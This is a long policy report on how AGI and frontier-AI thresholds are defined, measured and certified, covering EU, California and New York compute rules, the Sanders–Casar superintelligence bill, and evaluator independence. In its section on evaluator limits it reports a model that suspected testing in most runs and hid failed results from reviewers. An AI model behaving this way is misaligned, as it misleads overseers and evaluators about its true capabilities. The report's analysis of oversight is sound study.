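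Employers may have the opposite incentive, to exaggerate their use of AI. A company that blames job cuts on AI sounds more modern than one that blames falling sales, and investors may reward it for seeming ahead of its rivals. The investment adviser Delphia paid a penalty for false claims about its use of AI, but it is unclear how common such exaggeration is. In WalkMe's survey, 53.6% of employees had felt that a senior leader did not fully understand the AI strategy that the leader was promoting, which could reflect ignorance as easily as dishonesty. Omni Calculator found that the leaders who push AI hardest are among the most likely to secretly avoid using it.

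Adika argues that the promised savings are missing from company accounts. If 50,000 employees each saved an hour a week, a company would save about 200,000 hours a month, worth $4 million or $5 million, and he doesn't see that money. AI may save less time than people think. Or workers who hide their use of AI may keep the time they save, in which case the accounts would look the same even if the AI worked very well. Adika's company sells a remedy for disappointing results, so he has an interest in pointing them out.

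Universities' incentives are mostly guesswork. A university that sells degrees as proof of ability has a reason to play down how much coursework AI can do, while a department that wants research funding has a reason to play it up. Schilke and Reimann's experiments support only the narrower claim that a professor who grades with AI has a reason to keep quiet about it, because students trust professors less when they find out.

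Benchmark designers could gain whether AI passes or fails their tests. A test that AI fails draws attention to its designers, who lose that attention once every model passes. But a company that does well on a test may make it famous by advertising the score. These incentives plausibly affect how designers describe results, but the clearest recent case doesn't fit. ARC Prize published Astra's near-perfect score even though Astra had saturated the foundation's newest test.

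Commentators who have made public forecasts have their reputations at stake, and sometimes money too. Gary Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage gives Marcus a reason to judge borderline cases harshly and Brundage a reason to judge them generously. People who announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, such as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, also have a reason not to change their minds. Almost anyone with a record of predictions has such interests, and they don't show that a particular judgement is biased. Marcus's remark that Astra might be a "genuine advance" deserves extra weight because it went against his interest.

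### Does using AI make people better judges of it?

Experience with AI seems to reduce hostility to people who use it, though not reliably. Frequent users in Reif and colleagues' studies were less likely to consider other users lazy. However, Schilke and Reimann found that trust still fell among people who knew AI well and used it often. A favourable attitude to technology weakened the effect but did not remove it. In the study of family doctors, younger people penalised AI use more than older people did, which is surprising if familiarity reduces the penalty.

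In YouGov's July poll, people who said they used AI a lot were also more likely than those who rarely or never used it to consider it better than humans at factual questions, complex reasoning and creative work. Frequent users may have discovered abilities that other people overlook. But people who already think highly of AI are also more likely to use it, and a poll taken at one time can't separate the two explanations.

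A higher opinion isn't necessarily more accurate. An earlier YouGov poll, from April 2026, found that 41% of daily AI users knew that "LLM" stands for "large language model", compared with 34% of people overall. That is a small advantage, although people can judge a tool well without knowing its technical name. In WalkMe's survey, Gen Z workers, the youngest group, were the most confident in using AI, at 94.1%. They were also the most likely to admit to overstating their skills, and 31% of them said that doing so had caused a real problem at work, compared with 7% of baby boomers.

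A direct test would randomly assign some people to use a current model for several weeks and others to go without. Both groups would then predict how the model would do on unfamiliar tasks, and researchers would compare the predictions with the results. If experience helps, the users' predictions should be more accurate than the other group's, both on tasks where the model fails and on tasks where it succeeds. Researchers would need to repeat the test with each major model, because someone who learned in 2025 what AI couldn't do may now be wrong about much of it.

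## What do laws use in place of a test for AGI?

The main laws on advanced AI, in the European Union, California and New York, rely mostly on a proxy, the amount of computation used to train a model. They do not require anyone to decide whether a system is AGI. Two bills in the US Congress address AGI more directly. One would have defence officials study it. The other, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026, would outlaw AI that surpasses people and any system with one of six traits that could lead to such AI.

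Laws measure training computation, or "compute", in floating-point operations (FLOP). One operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.

### "Significant generality" in Europe

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models". These are models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act doesn't compare models with people, so this is a much lower bar than AGI. It also doesn't specify how many tasks count as a wide range.

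The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or generate images or video from a written description. The Commission, which enforces these obligations, decided that a precise list of abilities was not feasible because the models and their uses vary so much. It calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one at present.

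Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about 10²³ FLOP. The Commission settled on this figure after a public consultation. Its earlier examples had included smaller models from universities and research non-profits, and it decided the Act should not cover models of that kind. The threshold therefore partly reflects whom regulators wanted to subject to the Act's paperwork, and is not a finding about how much compute produces generality.

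The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A program that only transcribes speech or only plays chess is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. A model below the compute threshold still counts if its abilities are unusually broad. The vague wording therefore matters mainly in unusual cases, because the threshold settles the ordinary ones.

### Europe's stricter category

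The Act places heavier duties on companies whose general-purpose models have "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still has that figure, so the Digital Omnibus, the EU's package of amendments that summer, did not change it. These companies must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

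A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the compute threshold. The company can learn this before training starts, because it has to plan how much compute to use. The notice gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵.

The company can argue in the same notice that its model is an exception. The legal category depends on "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the company can submit actual or forecast benchmark results to show that its model is less capable than those models. The company has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must show the company a draft decision and let it respond.

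To get an exemption, a company would usually have to persuade the Commission that its model is less capable than the leading ones, perhaps while telling customers the opposite. This makes denying a capability more awkward than it is under most company safety frameworks. The Commission also does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption, though a company can use them to meet its duties.

The Commission can also place a model below 10²⁵ FLOP in the stricter category, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. This lets regulators reach a capable model that was trained with less compute, although someone has to notice the model first. The European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists the criteria, which begin with other measures of size, such as the number of parameters and the amount of data, but also include benchmarks and the number of users. After six months,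 the company can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher than Europe's. It covers "frontier" models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be in Europe's stricter category but outside California's law.

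Most of the law's duties apply to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state. The revenue threshold is a poor measure of what a model can do, but it limits these duties to companies that can probably afford to comply.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) describes frontier models as "the largest and most powerful" AI systems. The law's test measures only size, though larger models are usually more powerful. No California agency classifies models, so each developer determines whether the law applies to it. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. In court, a developer could dispute the count of operations or its revenue. Unlike in Europe, it couldn't avoid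 the law by showing that its large model had unremarkable capabilities, and the state couldn't apply the law to a small model because it was highly capable.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a training cost of more than $100 million. That version also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A distilled model can gain much of the stronger model's ability with a small fraction of the compute, so a law that counts only the distilled model's own training can miss it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. New York's attorney general can also sue developers.

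### Why lawmakers count compute

A regulator can't test what a model can do until the model exists, and by then its developer may already be using it internally. Compute is known earlier. It is also fairly easy to estimate, either from the number of chips and how long they ran or from the size of the model and its training data. A common formula for the second method is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the compute in FLOP, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model trains. Two engineers who dislike each other's views on intelligence should still get about the same answer.

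A company also can't restart the count by renaming an updated model, because the Commission treats everything the company does to a model after its main training run as further development of the same model.

### How the line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose they need only a third as much each year, the rate that Anthropic uses as an example in its own policy. These two models are invented:

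| | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Average test score | Above 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 70% | Yes |
| Newer model, one year later | 50 billion | 13 trillion | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 70% | No |

The two models are equally capable, but the law presumes that only the older one poses a systemic risk. For a model that first needed 10²⁶ FLOP, it would take longer before developers could match it with less than the 10²⁵ threshold. At this rate it would take about 2.1 years, because a threefold reduction each year compounds to about tenfold in that time.

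Whether this is a failure depends on what the threshold is for. The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to rise as the best models improve, so the newer model may no longer belong in the stricter category if better ones have appeared. On that view, the threshold should probably rise over time. But if the worry is that a model could help someone make a pathogen, a rival's release of a more capable model doesn't reduce the danger, and the threshold should fall.

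The Act requires the Commission to adjust the thresholds when necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art", and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the thresholds, but cheaper computing is a reason to raise them, because it lets leading developers train much larger models.

To keep up with a threefold gain each year, the Commission would have to lower the threshold from 10²⁵ to about 10²³, today's threshold for ordinary general-purpose models, within just over four years. It would then receive notices about many models whose developers had used compute inefficiently.

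Training compute also doesn't measure the effect of choices made after training. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on how much it reasoned and which harness it used, although its training compute was the same.

### A definition with little at stake

A US Senate bill from July 2025, S. 2604, defines AGI as AI with the "potential to match or exceed human intelligence" on most cognitive tasks, according to BillTrack50's summary. The bill would have the secretary of defence set up a committee on AGI by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2604 (119th)*. The committee's work would end on 31 December 2027.

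This definition leaves open the usual questions about which tasks and which people, and "potential" might even cover a system that nobody has finished building. The vagueness hardly matters here, because the committee's job would be to study AGI and prepare for it. Members could study a system even if they disagreed about whether it was AGI, and no developer would lose a licence or pay a fine because its system fitted the definition.

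### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Much more would depend on the wording of the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence, pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and describes the bill as unlikely to pass Congress.

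The sponsors have described the target in at least three ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary of the plan, defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Most researchers would use the term AGI for a system that only matches people. Chen and colleagues argued in February that the best models already had human-level intelligence, so under the summary's definition they would have to conclude that superintelligence was already here.

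When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, Cappelletti reported that its definition required a system either to *exceed* human cognitive ability or to be able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. In a broadcast interview in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar instead described superintelligence as AI too powerful for people to control or turn off. How hard a system is to control is a separate matter from how intelligent it is. A fairly unintelligent program might be impossible to turn off if it copied itself across the internet, and a highly intelligent one might stop whenever its owner asked.

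The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the bill lists six such traits and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

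### Would it ban systems that already exist?

Reason argues that the ban would cover existing systems. Its best evidence is a September press release in which the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. If that is true, the leading developers already have systems with two of the banned traits.

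A court would look mainly at the text of the law, not at a press release. The word "automate" seems easier to dispute than "greatly" accelerating research. The bill refers to automating "the process" of research, and a defence lawyer could point out that people still choose most of the problems and judge the results. METR estimated that research at Anthropic had doubled in speed, and it would be much harder to argue that doing two years' work in one is not a great acceleration, though the lawyer could cite METR's range of uncertainty. According to Reason, by contrast, people could argue over whether this doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" is clear.

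The deception trait looks even broader. GPT-4.5 usually passed for a person in Turing tests when playing a character, so a chatbot from early 2025 could qualify if a court read "deceive humans" literally.

The closest thing to a reply is Casar's statement in September, before the criticism, that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. This is compatible with Reason's reading, because the bill could ban every leading chatbot and still allow a program that predicts protein structures. The sponsors could also reply that they mean to stop today's most advanced systems, which they consider dangerous. The dispute would then be about policy rather than drafting, but the word "superintelligence" in the bill's title would be misleading.

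The penalties would also affect what developers look for. Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Someone is generally reckless if they know about a serious risk and ignore it, so a company might be legally safer if it never ran a test that could reveal the risk. A company that found a banned trait would already possess an illegal system. In September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and in November Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for faster AI research. Under this bill, a prosecutor could have used either statement as evidence.

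In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives this narrower aim some support. He considers fully closed-loop self-improvement a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute or superintelligence, and he distinguishes between handing a task to AI, automating the task, and automating the whole process. A regulator could check whether people still had to approve steps between one model and the next. Such approval is easier to observe than intelligence, but a company could satisfy the requirement by having an employee approve everything without reading it.

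Casar's proposal doesn't yet specify what would be banned. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once, without defining it.

### Counting or judging

| Law or bill | What officials measure | Who decides | What follows | How a developer can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Breadth of ability; normally 10²³ FLOP and type of output | The company at first, then the Commission | Documentation and copyright duties | Show that the model is narrow |
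| EU, systemic risk | Ability close to the best models; presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission | Risk assessment, incident reports, security | Submit evidence with the notice, or ask for reassessment after designation |
| California (SB 53) | 10²⁶ operations; revenue for most duties | The company, then a court | Published safety framework, incident reports | Dispute the count or the revenue in court |
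| New York (RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025) | 10²⁶ operations and training cost; special rule for distilled models | The company, then a court | Safety plan, incident reports | Dispute the figures in court |
| S. 2604 (bill) | Potential to match people on most cognitive tasks | A defence committee | Study only | Nothing to contest |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Superhuman ability, or any of six traits | A new department; courts in criminal cases | Prohibition, possible prison | Deny the trait, or argue that the wording is too vague |

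If a law sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, people can agree that a model crossed it and still disagree about whether that matters. A ban on AI that can "greatly accelerate" research covers an ability they would agree is important, but they would argue about whether a particular model has it. Lawmakers can remove one of these problems only by accepting more of the other. Developers can plan around a number, sometimes by training a model that stays just below it. The word "greatly" is harder to plan around, but it also leaves honest developers unable to tell in advance whether their next model will be legal.

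Whether a law should use a compute threshold or a list of traits depends on the consequences of a mistake. A developer whose harmless model crosses California's compute threshold has to publish some unnecessary documents, whereas someone could go to prison if a harmless model fits the list of traits in the Sanders and Casar bill. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, so the bill's broadest traits might not survive a challenge.

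Europe's stricter category combines the two methods. Compute determines which companies must notify regulators, and evidence about a model's abilities determines the exceptions. A US bill from 2025, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, would go further by having the Department of Energy test advanced systems itself, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violators, according to Congress Docket. Test results could settle some of the argument over words like "greatly", but they can't help with a cheap, capable model that falls below the compute threshold and is never tested.

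## Who should decide that a threshold has been crossed?

A well-written threshold can still fail if the people who apply it gain from a particular answer. Most of the contracts, policies and laws described above leave at least the first decision to the developer. Expert panels, independent testers and government institutes could take over some of this work, but they need access to the models, and usually only the developer can provide it.

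### Who does what

Applying a threshold requires people to write the criterion, measure the system, certify that the result meets the criterion, and revise the criterion when it stops working well. If a driving school wrote the driving test, examined its own pupils, issued their licences and could lower the pass mark, other road users would have little reason to trust the licences, even if the pupils drove well.

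Besides rating definitions of AGI, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes a "governance audit" of the people behind a criterion. Aguilera Briones records who wrote it, who gains or loses from the verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it or appeal, and who can revise the criterion and what they must disclose. Applied to some of the criteria in this report, the audit gives these results:

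| Criterion | Who wrote it | Who certifies | Outside check | Who can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | OpenAI | Nobody named | None | OpenAI, with no published process |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | None required | OpenAI, which publishes its reasons |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Anthropic | An ambition to have outside review | Anthropic, with a public log of changes |
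| OpenAI–Microsoft contract (October 2025) | The two companies | OpenAI declares AGI | Expert panel | The two companies, in private |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' definition | The researchers | The researchers | None yet | The researchers, apart from the underlying theory |

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does all four jobs. The public has no role in any of the company arrangements, even though it would suffer if a developer missed a dangerous ability.

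Aguilera Briones does not treat having an interest as proof of bad faith. He records financial interests separately from intellectual ones, since a professor attached to a theory is in a different position from a company with billions of dollars at stake. He admits that he would benefit professionally if institutions adopted his ideas.

The audit has no separate entry for measurement, so it doesn't easily describe METR's work at Anthropic, where outsiders did some of the measuring but the company kept the power to certify. It also covers only the formal rules. OpenAI holds every role under the Preparedness Framework, yet it used the framework to give Astra an inconvenient "Critical" rating. We can use the audit to decide where to look for bias, but we need other evidence to determine whether any occurred.

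### Different decisions need different thresholds

Even a neutral certifier will rarely know for certain whether a model has some ability. Suppose the certifier thinks the probability is $p$. Let $F$ be the cost of a false alarm, which means acting when the ability is absent, and $M$ the cost of a miss, which means failing to act when it is present. On average, acting costs $(1-p)F$ and waiting costs $pM$. Acting is therefore cheaper when

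$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If leaving extra cyberattack safeguards off a dangerous model would do nine times as much harm as adding them needlessly, the developer should add them once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/(1+9), or 10%.

For a contract that permanently transfers valuable rights when AGI arrives, the losses might be reversed, with 9 for transferring the rights by mistake and 1 for transferring them late. The parties should then wait until the probability that AGI has arrived is above 9/(9+1), or 90%.

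A single declaration of AGI works badly for both decisions. Suppose the certifier declares AGI when the probability passes 50%. At 40% there is no declaration, so the safeguards stay off, and the expected loss is 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, compared with 0.6 if they were added. At 60% the declaration transfers the rights, and the expected loss is again 3.6, compared with 0.6 for waiting. Lowering the threshold to 10% would fix the safeguards decision but make the contract decision much worse.

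It would be better for the certifier to publish the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, along with the supporting evidence. A regulator could then act at 10% while a court waited for 90%, even if they agreed about the model.

Nobody knows exactly how harmful each kind of error would be, but rough estimates are often enough. If a miss is between 4 and 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the probability that justifies acting is between 20% and 5%, so waiting for conclusive evidence would be a mistake. The formula also covers only the choice between acting fully and doing nothing, whereas a developer can often run another test or restrict a model to fewer users in the meantime.

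Weighing the possible harms is also partly a question of values, which testers have no special authority to settle. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, takes this view, arguing that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

Who decides matters because a developer's losses from a mistake differ from everyone else's. In the safeguards example, suppose the developer bears all of the 1 unit of harm from a false alarm, but only 1 of the 9 units from a miss, with other people bearing the rest. The developer's threshold is then 1/(1+1), or 50%. Even a developer that estimated the probability perfectly and reported it honestly would act far too late for the public.

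### Triggers that anyone can observe

Other industries have had expensive arguments about vague triggers. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* gives the example of catastrophe bonds, through which insurers pay investors to take on the risk of a rare disaster. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years over what the bond covered. Such bonds have since moved towards triggers that are easy to observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Similarly, companies that buy experimental drugs often promise the seller a further payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves the drug by a certain date.

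Both examples are less helpful for AI than they look. Investors can't change the wind speed at a weather station, but a developer can train a model on tasks like those in a benchmark. The more money depends on a score, the more reason the developer has to do so.

FDA approval is easy to observe only because a powerful agency has already made the difficult judgement. The drug contract can refer to that judgement instead of defining "safe and effective". No agency issues an equivalent approval for AGI, so a contract about AGI can't refer to one.

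Even a trigger that is measured honestly can miss the harm people care about. A storm may flood a city without reaching the specified wind speed, and a model may be dangerous although its training took less computation than a law specifies. Bond investors can accept this risk in return for a better price, but the people whom a dangerous model might harm have made no such agreement.

By 2026, contracts and laws about AI usually relied on observable triggers. OpenAI and Microsoft now use dates and revenue, and the main laws are based on the amount of computation used in training. These triggers work well for payments between two companies that mostly want to avoid a lawsuit. For safety, they are better used to start an investigation than to replace one.

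### Expert panels

A panel can weigh evidence that a simple trigger would miss, such as how well a model handles messy work. The best-known example is the panel OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in October 2025 to verify a declaration of AGI. It has issued no known rulings, and Aguilera Briones notes that it is unclear from the public documents whether the panel still has any function under the April 2026 terms.

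A better panel would need access to unreleased models and the power to open a case without waiting for a declaration. It should also publish its reasons and a probability that the threshold has been crossed, so that people making different decisions could use the same findings.

The hardest part of setting up a panel is choosing its members. Many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for developers, used to, or hope to. Excluding all of them would leave a panel with few conflicts of interest but perhaps too little expertise. In commercial arbitration, each side often picks one member, and those two pick a third. That works for a dispute between OpenAI and Microsoft, but it would leave out everyone else affected by the verdict.

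### Outside evaluators and trade secrets

Independent testing organisations can measure what a system does without having the power to certify that it has crossed a threshold. METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the most thorough recent example. It also shows the main weakness of outside evaluation, because Anthropic redacted most of the confidential evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

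Developers can have legitimate reasons to keep evidence secret, so full publication may not be the answer. A partial solution is for a second evaluator to examine the same confidential evidence and publish its own verdict. Readers still couldn't check the evidence, but they would no longer depend on one group's judgement. As far as possible, the developer should not choose both evaluators.

Payment can also compromise an evaluator. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes that the UK's national accreditation service certify testing firms that meet government requirements. This would help buyers identify competent firms. But even a competent firm has a reason not to upset its clients if it hopes for repeat business, and the British government thinks the domestic AI assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. METR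 avoided most of this conflict of interest by taking no payment from Anthropic.

### Government testing

Governments can pay for testing with public money, so their testers don't need developers as customers. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests leading models before release. It has no legal power to demand them, and in September 2026 its access broke down.

The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official said this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. The Trump administration reversed the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites the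 Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

Even that short a period could cover all the time a tester is supposed to have with a model before its release. The British institute already depended on the developers' goodwill, and it turned out to depend on a foreign government as well.

Governments also have interests. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the US administration dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A government that wants its own companies to win, or wants a powerful cyber model for its own agencies, is not a neutral judge of what a model can do. Aguilera Briones therefore warns that moving a definition from a foreign laboratory to a domestic ministry may only change who has captured it. He would require public reasons, review by courts or other bodies, and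 a say for several groups.

Most countries can't test the leading models and have to adopt criteria that others wrote. The 19 countries in one Latin American index receive about 1.1% of global AI investment but produce 6.6% of global economic output. Aguilera Briones suggests that such countries could at least employ enough analysts to challenge a threshold set elsewhere, which would cost far less than building their own AI industry.

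Countries can also share the work of testing. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network of government testers from nine countries and the European Union, including the US, Japan and Kenya but not China. The network began in 2024 and completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026. Shared methods would make results easier to compare, but the network is moving slowly for a field in which models saturated the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark within months.

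Evaluators with access to a model can still get a wrong result. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that when the British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. It also hid failed results from reviewers. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could lead even independent evaluators to underestimate what it can do.

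### What Parliament found missing

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report of 18 November 2026 listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Officials have no legal right to examine a model, no system for independently verifying a developer's safety claims, and no power to halt a release. The committee also pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the institute's assessment differs from the company's.

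A legal right of access would fix part of this. Britain could, for example, make testing a condition of selling an advanced model there. But most of the leading developers are in the US and China, and one of them might skip the British market. Testing after release would also come too late for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take the copies back.

### Fixing the criteria first

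Developers and testers can avoid some arguments by writing the criterion before they see the results. Aguilera Briones adds that they should number and date each version of the criterion, and apply changes only to later results. A critic can then tell an improvement to the test from an attempt to change the verdict.

ARC Prize did most of this when it replaced ARC-AGI-1 with ARC-AGI-2. It explained the change publicly and gave the new test a new name. But scores on the two tests are not comparable, so people could not follow a model's progress from one to the other. METR handled the same problem better when it enlarged its set of tasks, because it published old and new results for the same models.

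If a rule had limited threshold changes to models trained afterwards, Anthropic's clarification of its research threshold in July would have raised no suspicion about the company's motives.

A fixed criterion can become obsolete. If a new kind of cyberattack appears that nobody had listed, developers should not have to wait a year for a committee to add it. One answer is to let a safety body tighten a threshold immediately and justify the change later, but loosen one only after a public review, because a brief false alarm about safeguards usually does much less harm than a missed danger. A contract that transfers rights would be fairer if it banned sudden changes in either direction.

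### Protecting staff who report concerns

Panels and evaluators can examine only what they know about. If a developer keeps a strong model secret or leaves an awkward result out of a report, its staff may be the only people who can reveal it. For example, if METR had not seen the private version of Anthropic's August report, only employees would have known that Anthropic expressed more doubt in it than in the public version.

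Protection for these employees is patchy. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak whistleblower protection as one of ten gaps in Britain. California's SB 53 provides more protection. It bars developers of the largest models from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires the biggest companies to provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

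Laws of this kind work best when an employee can point to a clear danger or a broken rule. Disputes over thresholds are often less clear. An engineer may think her company interpreted ambiguous results too generously, but she would probably struggle to show that this was a serious danger, and she might reveal trade secrets if she tried. A legal right to take such doubts to a government tester in confidence would help more than a right to go to the press.

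Published criteria also make it easier for staff to speak up, because an employee can report that a model passed a specific test and that the company left the result out. If the company has never defined AGI, an employee who says it has secretly built AGI is only giving an opinion.

### The case for leaving it to developers

Developers know their systems far better than anyone else. They have seen how a model behaved during training, which tests it failed and how their own staff use it. They can also act at once, whereas outside evaluators need time. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, about as long as OpenAI took to go from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2.

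This argument has become stronger as developers use their models internally before release. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge during development, when outsiders may not know that a model exists. The institute would rather help the industry develop good practice than mandate requirements. Rules that outsiders wrote without the industry's help might be useless or quickly outdated.

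Developers have also shown that they can make costly admissions, as OpenAI did when it rated Astra "Critical".

Still, a developer's knowledge of its system is a reason for it to do the measuring, but doesn't show that it should also certify the result. Drug companies know their products best and run most of the trials, but the FDA decides whether they may sell them. The cost rule gives another reason to separate the two roles, because even an honest developer would act too late if other people bore most of the harm.

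The speed of AI development is a more serious problem. If every model had to wait for a full outside review, developers would release useful products late, and reviewers would have to rush. A workable compromise might let a developer declare on its own that a model had crossed a safety threshold, and add safeguards the same day, but require an outsider's agreement to conclude that a borderline model had not crossed it. Europe's AI Act already does something like this for models above its computation threshold, since the stricter duties apply unless the company persuades the Commission otherwise.

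In a contract, the same principle would prevent either party from deciding alone whether an event has occurred when it stands to gain money from the decision. Under that rule, OpenAI could not have ended its payments to Microsoft by declaring AGI on its own, and Microsoft could not have kept them going by refusing to agree.

### Britain's proposal for independent checks

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should be able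 to trust that AI serves good purposes.

The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Burnham was responding partly to a warning from the AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations". According to Faisal, the institute's letter also cited Anthropic's report that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Nobody outside the company had audited that figure. Even the government's experts had to describe progress toward self-improving AI partly with numbers that a developer had chosen to share.

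The proposal would separate some of the jobs that developers now combine. The institute, a public body, would help to write the criteria, and it plans to publish details of new international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Independent experts would do at least some of the checking. But the announcement doesn't specify who would appoint these experts, whether they could examine unreleased models, or what would happen if they disagreed with a developer. For now, Burnham is offering companies the institute's help with evaluation, and they can decline.

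The British government's latest budget also provides £500 million for testing advanced AI, improving cyber defences and protecting public services such as schools and hospitals. The money should help the institute keep skilled staff, but the gap in September came from lost access, which a larger budget would not have restored.

International support for independent checks is uncertain. In September the G20's members backed an American preference for using existing regulators over creating new ones for AI, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Independent checks need not conflict with that preference, since an existing safety or standards agency could oversee them. The US has also become somewhat more willing to impose duties on developers. On 9 October its AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents.

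Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the US and China to take part in the compact. The compact's experts could check very little if these two countries, where most leading developers are based, refused to let them in.
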